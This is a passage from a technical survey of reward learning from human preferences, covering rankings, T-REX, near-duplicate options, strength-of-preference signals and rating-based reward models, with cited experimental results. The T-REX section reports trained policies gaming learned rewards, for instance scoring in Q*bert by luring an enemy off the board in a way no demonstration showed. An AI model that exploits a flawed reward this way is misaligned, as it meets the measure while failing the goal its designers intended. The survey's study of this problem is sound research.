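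The alternative is to fit the Plackett–Luce formula to the whole ranking. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that both methods converge on the true reward as data accumulate, and that fitting the whole ranking gives the smaller error in the long run. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that people choose as Plackett–Luce describes.

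In practice, the advantage of whole rankings is hard to find. Katkuri and colleagues had a vision-language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rank images of a simulated robot arm by its progress on a task. For each of three tasks, they trained reward models on rankings of three, four or five images, either whole or split into pairs. Splitting gave the higher average success rate in six of the nine matched comparisons, and whole rankings did in the other three. The largest gap in favour of whole rankings was 26% against 7%, on a button-pressing task with rankings of five images, and it was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

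In the same experiment, rankings did not clearly outperform plain comparisons. Four comparisons per round led to success rates of 89%, 39% and 38% on the three tasks. Four rankings of four images, which contain six times as many pairs, led to 86%, 48% and 41% with the Plackett–Luce fit. Each figure averages only five runs that varied widely, so a moderate benefit could have gone unnoticed. The annotator was also a machine, so the results don't reflect the fatigue that long lists can cause in people.

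Work on language models has moved from training reward models to training the policy directly. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) describes the basic step of putting DPO's implicit reward into the Plackett–Luce formula. The Z(x) terms cancel as they do for pairs. Other methods change the loss. LiPO, according to *Follow the Winners* (2026), gives more weight to the pairs that matter most for a chosen measure of ranking quality.

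Longer rankings are also more likely to contain mistakes. In *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026) modified the Plackett–Luce objective to allow for rankings that are partly wrong because of near-ties or inconsistent annotators. Their version did about as well as the ordinary one on clean rankings and better on noisy ones.

### Ranked demonstrations

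Rankings can also make poor demonstrations useful. A learner given a ranking of several clumsy attempts can try to work out what made some better than others and do more of it. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) built a method called T-REX on this idea in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*.

T-REX starts from a list of trajectories ordered from worst to best. It trains a neural network to assign each state a reward, so that higher-ranked trajectories have higher total rewards, using the Bradley–Terry loss on pairs. Twelve demonstrations give only 66 pairs, and their order carries at most 29 bits, which is very little for training a network. T-REX therefore trains on thousands of short snippets, each given the rank of the trajectory it came from. For most Atari games, it also pairs snippets so that the one from the better trajectory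 starts no earlier than the one from the worse trajectory, which encourages rewards that rise as the game advances. Ordinary reinforcement learning then trains a policy on the learned reward.

Most of the demonstrations came from partly trained programs, and the researchers ranked them by true score. In a second test, paid workers watched pairs of videos and said which performance was better. Six answers were collected for each pair, and the majority decided. The scores below come from the best of three training runs in each case.

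| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, workers' judgments | Workers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 | 63% |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 | 88% |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0 | 59% |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 3 | 78% |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 | 80% |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 | 76% |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 | 80% |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 | 85% |

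T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games when it used the true ranking, and in five when it used the workers' judgments. On simulated robots, it beat the best demonstration in seven of eight sets. When Brown and colleagues deliberately scrambled the ranking for the Hopper robot, performance held up until about 15% of the pairs were wrong. They also tried T-REX on games played by human novices, again ranked by true score, and it beat the best novice in three of five games.

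All this assumes that whatever separates the good demonstrations from the bad ones will still mark improvement beyond the best of them. Suppose that in every cup demonstration the slower run spilled less and ranked higher. A reward for slowness would fit the ranking perfectly, but a robot trained on it might move so slowly that it never crossed the room. Something similar happened in Pong, where the fitted reward came to favour long, close games. The huge Q*bert score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the fitted reward tracked the true score poorly there. The policy got its points by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a trick that appeared in none of the demonstrations.

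### Near-duplicates

Under Plackett–Luce, the odds between two options don't depend on what else is on the list. Run B is 2.7 times as likely as run A to be picked first, with or without run C. Economists and statisticians call this independence of irrelevant alternatives, and it fails when two options are nearly the same.

*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a program that guesses people's favourite pet. Half the users prefer dogs and half prefer cats, so "dog" and "cat" each get half the choices. When the program adds a third answer, "feline", dog lovers still pick "dog". Cat lovers don't mind which word they get, so "cat" and "feline" receive a quarter each, and the odds of "dog" against "cat" rise from even to 2 to 1. Under the model, those odds must stay even, so it predicts a third for each answer. Its predicted share for "dog" therefore falls from a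 half to a third, although no dog lover has changed preference. The error comes from assuming independent noise, when anyone who is unusually fond of "cat" will be just as fond of "feline".

This can make the fitted reward favor the kind of response that fewer people prefer. Suppose 60% of people prefer one kind of response and 40% prefer another, and annotators pick the best of three responses, two of which are of the more popular kind. The 60% split evenly between those two, giving each 30%, while the third response gets 40%. The fitted reward then puts the less popular kind ahead by log(4/3), or 0.29. This is more likely when the policy already tends to produce what most people want, because more of the responses being compared are then similar good answers.

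Xu and colleagues reproduced the effect with a real reward model. They asked whether Oppenheimer had won a Nobel Prize, collecting short answers from GPT-3.5 and fuller ones from GPT-4. GPT-4, simulating annotators, chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time. When trained on pairs, the reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test cases. When trained on choices among one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, it did worse than a coin toss. The experiment used a single prompt, but arithmetic explains the result. When three GPT-4 answers split the 70%, each gets about 23%, which is less than the 30% left for the GPT-3.5 answer.

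Full rankings are safer in the 60–40 example. If everyone ranks all three responses and orders the two similar ones at random, the Plackett–Luce fit puts the popular kind ahead by 0.69. The direction is right, but the gap is too large, since direct comparisons between the two kinds would give log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. Splitting the rankings into pairs is less efficient when the Plackett–Luce model holds, but it does better in this example, where the model doesn't hold, because it gives exactly 0.41.

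Scores fitted to pairwise comparisons can also depend on which options are included. When people disagree, an option's score depends on its record against every opponent in the data, so changing the opponents can change the score. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) defines a formal test of whether adding a near-copy of an existing option leaves the fitted reward almost unchanged, and proves that one RLHF algorithm fails it. In a simulation in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), a policy trained on two options almost always produced the one that most people preferred. After a third option was added to the data, the policy almost always produced the other of the original two.

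## How much better: strength of preference

Comparisons and rankings record only the order of people's preferences. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that developers can't determine which language model is best from this order alone, however many comparisons people supply.

Whitfill and Slocum's argument starts from the fact that a training update that improves some answers can make others worse. They followed 100 held-out comparisons through a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the comparisons ended with a higher loss than they started with.

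Whether a trade-off is worth making depends on the size of the gains and losses. Suppose model A corrects a dangerous error in a medical answer, while model B improves the spelling and style of two other answers. If the medical correction is worth 100 and each small improvement is worth 0.2, A is far better. But pairwise comparisons don't record these sizes. They show one win for A and two for B, so a method that counts wins picks B.

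Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm that receives only comparisons can always find the best available model. Their proof uses two models and two prompts, with each model giving the better answer to a different prompt. Suppose two developers agree on which answer is better for each prompt but disagree on which prompt matters more. They would label every pair identically, so the algorithm would return the same model to both, and one of them would get the wrong model.

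The theorem covers RLHF, DPO and any other way of processing the labels, but it is a worst-case result. Every algorithm fails for some preferences, but not necessarily for most. If one available model gives the best answer to every prompt, the order of the answers is enough to identify it, because choosing it doesn't require accepting a worse answer on any prompt. The theorem also covers only comparisons between answers to the same prompt, so it wouldn't apply to a developer who could compare whole models. It assumes a single consistent judge who never picks the worse answer by mistake.

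The paper also shows that two reward functions rank all models the same way only if one equals the other times a positive constant, plus an amount that may differ from prompt to prompt. The missing information is therefore a common unit for rewards across prompts, though each prompt can have its own zero point.

### How large the loss can be

*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) estimates how much a developer can lose. It treats a pretrained model as a collection of strategies, and further training as learning which strategy to use for which prompt. The learner has unlimited computing power and can request unlimited, error-free comparisons during training. Its only limitation is that it can't choose the best strategy for each prompt separately, because prompts far outnumber the strategies and the kinds of prompt it can tell apart.

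Even then, for every pretrained model and every algorithm, there is some goal on which the trained model falls far short. In this worst case, the best achievable model scores higher by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies.

The small example in the table follows the pattern of one in the paper. The model has to use the same strategy for all three prompts.

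| Strategy | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total value | Ranking points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3 |

The last column shows each option's score under the Borda count, a voting rule that gives two points for each first place and one for each second place. Standard RLHF is equivalent to this rule, so it picks A, although C has the highest total value. C never comes first, but its value is always close to that of the top option.

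Zhao and colleagues suspect that careful reasoning often resembles strategy C. A model that backtracks, going back over its work to catch mistakes, is wordier than necessary on easy problems but does better on hard ones. For 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, they had Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for an annotator, choose between an answer with backtracking and one without. It usually chose the one without. However, both answers in every pair were correct, so the test could not show the benefit of catching mistakes, only the drawback of extra words.

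A little numerical information about strength of preference would prevent much of this loss. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting rule that keeps the loss below a constant factor, however many strategies there are. In the original theorem, the number of numerical questions per voter grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies. Each voter corresponds to a prompt here, so the total could still be large. Annotators could provide this information by saying how much better one response is than another, or by flagging especially bad responses.

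### What choice frequencies reveal

The usual reply is that comparisons do contain information about strength of preference, because people are inconsistent and the Bradley–Terry model can be used to estimate the gap between two options from how often people pick each one. The convergence proof by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao relies on this kind of estimate. The proof is consistent with the two theorems above because they assume that annotators make no random errors.

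Whitfill and Slocum object with two examples. In the first, two answers are identical except for an obvious spelling mistake. In the second, one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives advice that could kill someone. People would choose the better answer nearly every time in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model would assign about the same difference in value to both pairs. Choice frequencies measure how easily people can tell which answer is better, and a trivial difference can be very easy to see.

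Even if frequencies did track importance, large gaps would be hard to measure. At a gap of 5, the model predicts about one wrong choice in 150, so 100 annotators would be unanimous about half the time. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) proves that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, the error of an estimate based only on choices grows exponentially with the size of the rewards.

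Most pairs also have only one label, so the reward model has to infer from similar pairs how often annotators would prefer each response, and this can work badly. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) compared pairs on which several annotators agreed with pairs on which they disagreed. Reward models predicted similar gaps in reward for both kinds, even after training on every annotator's label.

The reply also depends on knowing how frequencies relate to values. Suppose people instead choose each answer in proportion to its value. Answers worth 0.8 and 0.4 would split the votes two to one, and so would answers worth 0.02 and 0.01 to another prompt. Zhao and colleagues prove that under this rule the loss can grow in proportion to the number of strategies, even with unlimited data.

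### Grades and sliders

The simplest remedy is to grade each comparison, for example as "slightly better" or "significantly better". The developer then has to decide how each grade affects training. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes three common ways of changing the Bradley–Terry loss, which is a function of d, the reward gap in favour of the preferred answer.

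| Method | Loss for one pair | Settings, strongest grade first |
|---|---|---|
| Margin, from Llama 2 | −log σ(d − m) | m = 3, 2, 1, 0 |
| Weighting, from HelpSteer2 | −m log σ(d) | m = 3, 2, 1 |
| Soft label | −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d) | p = 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65 |

Suppose the current gap is 2 and the annotator gave the strongest grade. The ordinary loss pushes the gap wider with a gradient of magnitude 0.12. A margin of 3 raises that magnitude to 0.73, and a weight of 3 raises it to 0.36. The soft label instead moves the gap towards a fixed target, which is 2.9 for the strongest grade and 0.6 for the weakest.

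Developers set these numbers by hand and choose different ones. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes weights of 10, 3 and 1, so a "much better" pair counts ten times as much as a "slightly better" one. Under HelpSteer2's weights, it counts three times as much. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) spaces the grades evenly by default.

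Afsharrad and colleagues learn the spacing between grades from the data. They assume that an annotator forms a noisy impression of the gap in quality between two answers and picks the grade whose boundaries it falls between. Training adjusts the boundaries along with the reward model. With boundaries at 0.5, 1.5 and 3, for example, a true gap of 2 would get the top grade 27% of the time, the middle grade 35%, the lowest grade 20% and a tie 11%. Annotators would favour the worse answer 8% of the time.

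The researchers trained three language models on each of two HelpSteer datasets and tested them on two benchmarks. Their main version had the best average in 7 of the 12 comparisons, and hand-set methods had the best in 4 of the other 5. The main version was clearly better at predicting the grades themselves. On 448 held-out pairs, it came within one grade of the annotator 72.5% of the time, compared with 48.7% for the best hand-set method, which used boundaries that the researchers fitted after training. But it still measures strength of preference in units of the annotators' noise, so a grade of "significantly better" for an obvious spelling correction would also make it overestimate the improvement.

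Judgments of slight preference may carry little information. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated five-point comparisons after three days without seeing their first answers. They favoured the same response in 68% of 75 cases. The "slightly better" judgments were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" ones.

Another approach is to ask which of two preferences is stronger. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) asks a language model this question and uses the answers to set margins. The answers give only the order of the differences between options, not their sizes. If someone prefers A to C more strongly than B to A, the gap between A and C must be larger than the gap between B and A. *ResponseRank* cites a 1955 result that, under reasonable assumptions, enough judgments of this kind determine an interval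 scale. Whitfill and Slocum's theorem also does not apply to these judgments when the two preferences concern different prompts.

A slider allows finer answers than a few grades. Wilde and colleagues introduced the method for robots in 2021, and *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) sets out the mathematics. The slider runs from −1, a strong preference for one trajectory, to 1, a strong preference for the other. Its position is the difference in reward between the two trajectories divided by a saturation point, beyond which the person pushes the slider all the way to one end. The saturation point is a fraction of the largest reward difference between any two trajectories, and the learner estimates it along with the reward.

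The largest gap among the cup runs is 3. Someone who uses the end of the slider only for a gap that large would put B over A at 0.33 and A over C at 0.67. Someone who reaches the end at a gap of 1.5 would put the same two comparisons at 0.67 and 1. The second person's answer about A and C shows only that the gap is at least 1.5. In the model, the recorded position also includes random error and rounding to the nearest step.

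Bıyık tested sliders against comparisons that allowed the answer "about equal", using a simulated driving task with ten unknown reward weights. After 20 randomly chosen questions, the similarity between the learned and true weights was 0.75 with sliders and 0.64 with comparisons, where 1 is a perfect match. The simulated users followed the slider model that the learner assumed, with a noise level of 0.1. For the experiments with people, the researchers assumed a noise level of 0.35, based on pilot trials.

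In those experiments, a robot arm learned to serve a drink. One study had 18 participants and the other had 14, and each person answered ten questions per method. Rewards learned from sliders predicted new answers better than rewards learned from comparisons (p < 0.001), though the new answers were also slider positions. When participants watched the robot's final behaviour, their ratings did not differ significantly between the two methods. Participants found comparisons slightly but consistently easier (p < 0.01) and did not rate sliders as significantly more expressive.

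### Willingness to pay

A slider has no unit that people share. One person's 0.5 may be another's 0.8, and the same person may use the scale differently on different prompts. Whitfill and Slocum propose money as the unit, because five dollars is worth five times as much as one. Annotators state the most they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. The reward model then learns to make each reward gap equal the stated amount w, by minimising

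(r(better) − r(worse) − w)².

The researchers also put DPO's implicit rewards into this formula, which avoids the need for a separate reward model, and call this version cardinal DPO. To put people's amounts on the same scale, they divide each person's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts. They prove that the method always finds the best available model when it has accurate amounts for every pair of answers.

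They collected more than 25,000 judgments on responses from Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. The five hired labellers were a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelance labellers. No payments depended on their answers, and some labellers valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1 instead of in dollars. By their informal estimate, giving an amount took 6% to 10% longer than only ranking the responses. On a small shared set, the labellers agreed with each other about 67% of the time.

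The amounts contain information that the order lacks. A model trained on amounts predicted the amounts for held-out pairs with 56% less squared error than a model trained on the order alone. This comparison favors the first model, because only that model had learned to predict amounts. Whitfill and Slocum also note that the amounts don't follow the logistic distribution, and they count this against Bradley–Terry. That argument is weak, because Bradley–Terry assumes logistic noise in repeated judgments of one pair and makes no assumption about how gaps vary across thousands of different pairs.

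Three experiments tested whether the amounts lead to better models. The most direct one used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for a labeller to say which model was better overall. Cardinal DPO favoured the labeller's choice in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for ordinary DPO, which uses only the order. The methods disagreed in 48 cases, where cardinal DPO was right 92% of the time and ordinary DPO 33%. These figures add up to more than 100% because either choice counted as right when the labeller liked both models equally. The amounts therefore improved the decision in about two-thirds of the cases where they changed it. The researchers had piloted several designs and expanded one that looked promising, which may have inflated the gap.

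In the second experiment, an existing reward model supplied exact reward gaps in place of amounts given by people. Cardinal DPO's average reward was 50% higher than DPO's, and it was higher after 2,000 training steps than DPO's was after 14,000. This shows how much cardinal information helps when it contains no human error.

The third experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter model on human judgements of how much better one answer was than another. Most of the results below are the share of held-out pairs in which the model favoured the preferred answer.

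| Measure | DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs counted equally | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Pairs weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs weighted by importance, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Cardinal DPO did better where more was at stake and worse on style, as the argument predicts. But both methods were close to chance over all pairs, and the paper gives no error bars for these figures. The results also depend heavily on β, the weight that keeps the policy near its starting point. The table uses β = 0.1. At 0.01, the figures in the first row become 50% and 65%, and at 0.25 both fall to 34%.

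### Response time and agreement

Developers may also be able to infer strength without asking for it. People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference, and recording the time costs almost nothing. The usual model is drift diffusion, in which evidence builds up at a rate equal to the reward gap, plus random fluctuations, until it reaches a boundary at a or −a. The boundary it reaches determines the choice. For a gap d,

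P(better option) = σ(2ad) and average time = a × tanh(ad) / d.

With a = ½, the first formula is the Bradley–Terry model. The average time, given by the second formula, provides information that the choices lack. When the gap grows from 5 to 10, the chance of choosing the better option barely changes, from 99.3% to almost 100%, but the average time halves. Sawarni and colleagues use the times to avoid the exponential growth in error that comes from relying on choices alone.

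Response times can also help when people disagree. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that choices and response times together reveal a population's average preference, even if each anonymous person answers only once. Choices alone do not reveal this average. The proof assumes that everyone has the same decision boundary. The method worked on simulated data and on a dataset of choices between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) similarly finds that choices alone are not always enough for a reward model to adapt to new people from a few examples, and that adding response times solves the problem.

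According to *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025), even experiments that were not about timing often have time stamps from which researchers can recover response times. Echenique and colleagues note that the standard datasets for language models don't yet include response times. Reading time also makes response times harder to interpret for text. And if an obvious spelling mistake takes a second to spot while a lethal dosage takes a minute, the model would wrongly give the spelling mistake more weight.

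*ResponseRank* makes weaker assumptions. It sorts each annotator's comparisons separately by response time and trains the reward model to give faster choices larger gaps in reward. It uses only the order of the times and never compares a slow reader's times with a fast reader's. On simulated data, the method matched an ordinary Bradley–Terry model using 61% to 83% as many comparisons.

The same researchers then tested three signs of preference strength on MultiPref, a set of real comparisons of language-model answers with four annotations for each pair. Response time did not help, perhaps because annotators also had to grade and explain their choices while the clock ran. Using the strength that annotators stated, "slight" or "clear", raised the score on the RewardBench 2 benchmark by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Using agreement among the four annotators raised it by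 3 points, and matched the ordinary model's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. However, measuring agreement requires several annotators for each pair, and it may not separate slight preferences from strong ones, since all four would probably reject the spelling mistake as well as the lethal advice.

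## Numerical ratings and how a reward is fitted to them

If the steps on the scale are even, the difference between two ratings also measures how strongly people prefer one option to the other. People rate four kinds of thing.

| What the person rates | Example | A method that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| A single action, as it happens | A key press of approval when the robot slows down for a corner | TAMER (2009) |
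| A whole trajectory, or a clip of one | Four stars for cup run A | Rating-based reinforcement learning (2024) |
| A demonstration | 7 out of 10 for a person's own attempt to carry the cup | Score-based inverse reinforcement learning (2016) |
| A language model's response | Thumbs up or thumbs down | Kahneman–Tversky optimization (2024) |

In TAMER, which W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, a person watches a program act and presses keys to signal approval or disapproval. Supervised learning fits a model that predicts how the person would rate any action in any state, and the program takes the action with the highest predicted rating. The program ignores the ratings it might receive for later actions, because Knox and Stone assumed that a trainer who approves of an action has already considered where it leads. People react a fraction of a second late, so TAMER divides each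 signal among the last few actions. Ordinary users taught it to play Tetris within a few games. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), White, Wu and colleagues caution that taking the best-rated action at each moment may not produce the best policy in continuous control tasks, such as moving a robot's joints.

Live signals show the learner which moments were good or bad, but someone has to watch throughout. Rating a whole trajectory requires only one answer from the person, but the learner then has to work out which steps led to the rating.

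### Regression on the number

The simplest way to fit a reward to ratings is to train the reward model to predict them. If option x has the rating y, the loss is

loss = Σ (r(x) − y)²,

summed over all rated options. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, describe squared error as the typical choice for numerical scores. For a trajectory, r(x) is the sum of the predicted step rewards, as it is with comparisons.

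The subtraction treats ratings as an interval scale. To fit the data, the reward model has to assign rewards that differ by the same amount between 1-star and 2-star options as between 4-star and 5-star options, even if the annotator sees the first step as a small improvement and the second as a large one.

Uneven steps between ratings can change which policy scores highest. The annotator in the cup example gave 5 stars to run B, 4 to A and 1 to C, while the true values were 2, 1 and −1. Suppose a slow policy ends in run B 70% of the time and in run C 30% of the time. Its average true value is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × (−1) = 1.1, which is higher than the fast policy's 1. Its average star rating is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.8, which is lower than the fast policy's 4. A reward model that predicted every star rating perfectly would therefore train the robot to go fast and spill.

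Squared error also hides disagreement. If half the annotators give an option 1 star and half give it 5, the best prediction is 3, the same as if everyone had given it 3.

In 2016 Layla El Asri and colleagues used regression to learn a reward from scored demonstrations, and applied the method to a spoken dialogue system. An expert gives each recorded trajectory one overall score, and the method assumes the score equals the trajectory's return under a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. The learner can add up each feature over the trajectory, so finding the weights is a least-squares problem. The demonstrations can be poor, since low scores are informative too, and an expert can score old logs.

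Regression is still used for large models. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, had people rate generated images from 1 to 5 on visual quality and on freedom from structural errors and artefacts. Their reward model assigns a probability to each score, and the reward is the average score weighted by those probabilities. For example, probabilities of 0.1 for a 3, 0.6 for a 4 and 0.3 for a 5 give a reward of 4.2. They support their choice of ratings over comparisons only with example images.

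### Ordinal regression

Ordinal regression drops the assumption of even steps. It works like Afsharrad and colleagues' method for graded comparisons, except that the annotator's noisy impression is of a single option and not of the gap between two. Cut-points divide the possible impressions into bands, one per grade. With logistic noise,

P(grade k or lower) = σ(θk − r),

where r is the option's score and θk is the cut-point at the top of grade k. Subtracting the value for the grade below gives the probability of grade k alone. Training adjusts the scores and the cut-points together to make the recorded grades as probable as possible.

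Suppose the grades are "bad", "acceptable" and "good", with cut-points at 0 and 1.5. Run A has a score of 1, so the probability of "bad" is σ(0 − 1) = 0.27. The probability of "acceptable" or lower is σ(1.5 − 1) = 0.62, so the probability of "acceptable" is 0.62 − 0.27 = 0.35 and the probability of "good" is 1 − 0.62 = 0.38.

| Run | Score | Bad | Acceptable | Good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 2 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.62 |
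| A | 1 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| C | −1 | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.08 |

A stricter annotator might call run B "good" only 27% of the time and "bad" as often as before. Ordinal regression can fit these ratings by moving the upper cut-point from 1.5 to 3 and leaving B's score at 2. Regression on the numerical ratings would lower B's reward instead.

As in the Bradley–Terry model, the noise in the ratings sets the unit of reward, and the fit needs a penalty on large values in case annotators are perfectly consistent. Afsharrad and colleagues put this penalty on their cut-points. They could also make the cut-points symmetric, because their grades compare two answers, and swapping the answers should reverse the grade. A scale for single options has no such symmetry, so the learner must estimate every cut-point separately.

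### The rating-class model

White and colleagues adapted Christiano and colleagues' approach to ratings of single clips. An annotator watches a clip of one or two seconds and puts it in one of n classes, numbered from 0 (worst) to n − 1 (best). The model first rescales each clip's predicted return R to lie between 0 and 1:

R̃ = (R − Rmin) / (Rmax − Rmin),

where Rmin and Rmax are the lowest and highest predicted returns among the rated clips.

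The class boundaries B0 = 0, B1, …, Bn = 1 come from counting. Suppose an annotator has rated ten clips and called five "bad", three "acceptable" and two "good". The model sorts the clips by predicted return and puts the first boundary halfway between the fifth and sixth, and the second halfway between the eighth and ninth. Each band then holds as many clips as the annotator put in that class, though they may not be the same clips. Training reduces the mismatch. The probability that a clip belongs to class i is

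Q(i) = exp(−k(R̃ − Bi)(R̃ − Bi+1)) / Σj exp(−k(R̃ − Bj)(R̃ − Bj+1)),

and the loss is −log Q(the class the annotator chose), summed over clips. The product in the exponent is negative only when R̃ lies between the two boundaries, so the band that contains the return gets the highest probability. The constant k sets how sharply the model separates the classes.

With boundaries at 0.4 and 0.7, a clip at 0.5 belongs in the middle band. If k is 30, the probabilities for the low, middle and high bands are 0.11, 0.87 and 0.02. If k is 1, they are 0.33, 0.35 and 0.31, so the model barely distinguishes the bands.

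The term R̃² appears in every exponent and cancels, so the probability of the top class keeps rising until the return reaches 1, and that of the bottom class keeps rising until the return falls to 0. White and colleagues say that each class's probability peaks in the middle of its band, but this is roughly true only of the middle classes. *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) criticises the loss for ignoring the order of the classes, and adds a regression version. The criticism is only partly right, because the loss is larger when a clip's return is further from the band the annotator chose. With k at 30, a clip rated "good" adds 3.7 to the loss if its return is 0.5 and 17 if its return is 0.1.

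White and colleagues tested the method on two robot tasks, using 1,000 simulated ratings for the two-legged Walker and 2,000 for the four-legged Quadruped. The baseline learned from simulated comparisons. More rating classes helped on Walker, where the method beat the baseline with five or six, but hurt on Quadruped, where it beat the baseline with two or three. One of the researchers also rated clips of Half-Cheetah on scales of two to eight classes, with three training runs for each scale. Three to seven classes worked better than two or eight. In another study, with 20 people, policies trained on ratings did about as well as those trained on comparisons, or better.

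Later tests by the same group disagree about the best number of classes. Wu, White and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, report that the original method's score on Quadruped fell from 454 with three classes to 200 with six, while its score on Walker rose from 633 to 798. Rose, White and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got 149 on Quadruped with two classes and 478 with six. They suspect that uneven class sizes cause much of this inconsistency, since people give most ratings early in training, when the policy performs badly and few clips deserve a high rating.

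Rose and colleagues also varied k, and k = 1 gave the best average in four of six settings. At that value the boundaries matter little, and the loss mostly raises R̃ for highly rated clips and lowers it for poorly rated ones. They proposed a second formula, based on the distance from R̃ to the middle of each band. It is identical to the first when all bands are equally wide, and otherwise removes an advantage the first gives to wide bands. Neither formula was consistently better.

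### Using ratings only for their order

Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, discard the size of the ratings and keep the order. Each training step of their method, R4, has three parts:

1. Pick one trajectory at random from each rating class.
2. Add up the predicted rewards for each trajectory and rank the totals, starting from 0 for the lowest.
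3. Take the average squared difference between the ranks and the ratings.

If three trajectories have ratings of 1, 2 and 0 and the reward model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.67. An ordinary rank stays constant as a trajectory's total reward changes, then jumps when two totals swap places, so gradient descent can't use it. R4 therefore uses soft ranks, which approximate ordinary ranks but change smoothly.

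There are no class boundaries to set, and nothing pushes trajectories in the same class toward similar returns. Annotators can also add a class when they see a trajectory worse than any before it.

Kharyal and colleagues prove that, if the ratings contain no errors, a reward minimises the loss exactly when it ranks every trajectory above all those in lower classes. The true reward does this, but so do many others. If the cup runs fall into three different classes, rewards of 2, 1 and −1 fit perfectly, and so do rewards of 5, 1 and −1, although the two sets can favour different policies. R4 thus avoids assuming even steps by giving up the information that ratings might have given about strength of preference.

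When ratings are noisy, the best soft rank for a trajectory is its average rating. This orders trajectories correctly as long as better ones get higher ratings on average.

The researchers compared R4 with the rating-class model. In the table, higher scores are better, and each result with simulated ratings is an average of five runs.

| Task | Source of ratings | Rating-class model | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|
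| Reacher | Simulated, before training | −39.1 | −19.9 |
| Double pendulum | Simulated, before training | 8,486 | 9,212 |
| Half-Cheetah | Simulated, before training | 1,746 | 3,638 |
| Walker, walking | Simulated, during training | 77 | 737 |
| Walker, standing | Simulated, during training | 239 | 594 |
| Cheetah, running | Simulated, during training | 111 | 748 |
| Quadruped, walking | Simulated, during training | 438 | 501 |
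| Quadruped, running | Simulated, during training | 467 | 451 |
| Humanoid, standing | Simulated, during training | 5 | 537 |
| Reacher | Seven people | −44.6 | −27.7 |
| Hopper | Six people | 724 | 1,410 |

In the first three tasks, R4 either learned significantly faster or finished significantly higher, but not both. On the two Quadruped tasks, there was no significant difference. Given the same number of queries, three methods that learned from comparisons finished below R4 on all six tasks with ratings during training.

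The largest gaps are probably due partly to the experimental set-up. Rose and colleagues got scores of 839 to 931 on Walker from the rating-class model, using 1,000 ratings and a different reinforcement-learning algorithm, but the same model scored 77 in this comparison. R4 also had its own schedule for collecting ratings and its own way of choosing clips, but the rating-class model did no better when the researchers used both with it.

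The results with people are more convincing because both methods learned from the same ratings. Eight people took part, some of them in both tasks, and training used 100 ratings from each person per task. They chose their own scales, with 4 to 12 classes. R4's advantage was significant on both tasks (p < 0.006). R4 was also less affected by errors in a simulated test on the double pendulum, where the researchers moved some ratings up or down by one class. With 80% of the ratings altered, R4 did about as well as the rating-class model with 10% altered.

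### Good or bad

A thumbs up or down is a rating with two grades. The standard approach is to train a classifier, with a loss of −log σ(r) for a good response and −log σ(−r) for a bad one. This is ordinal regression with a single cut-point, fixed at zero. Liu, Xu and colleagues note that developers commonly train reward models for mathematical reasoning this way, labelling each response by whether its final answer was correct.

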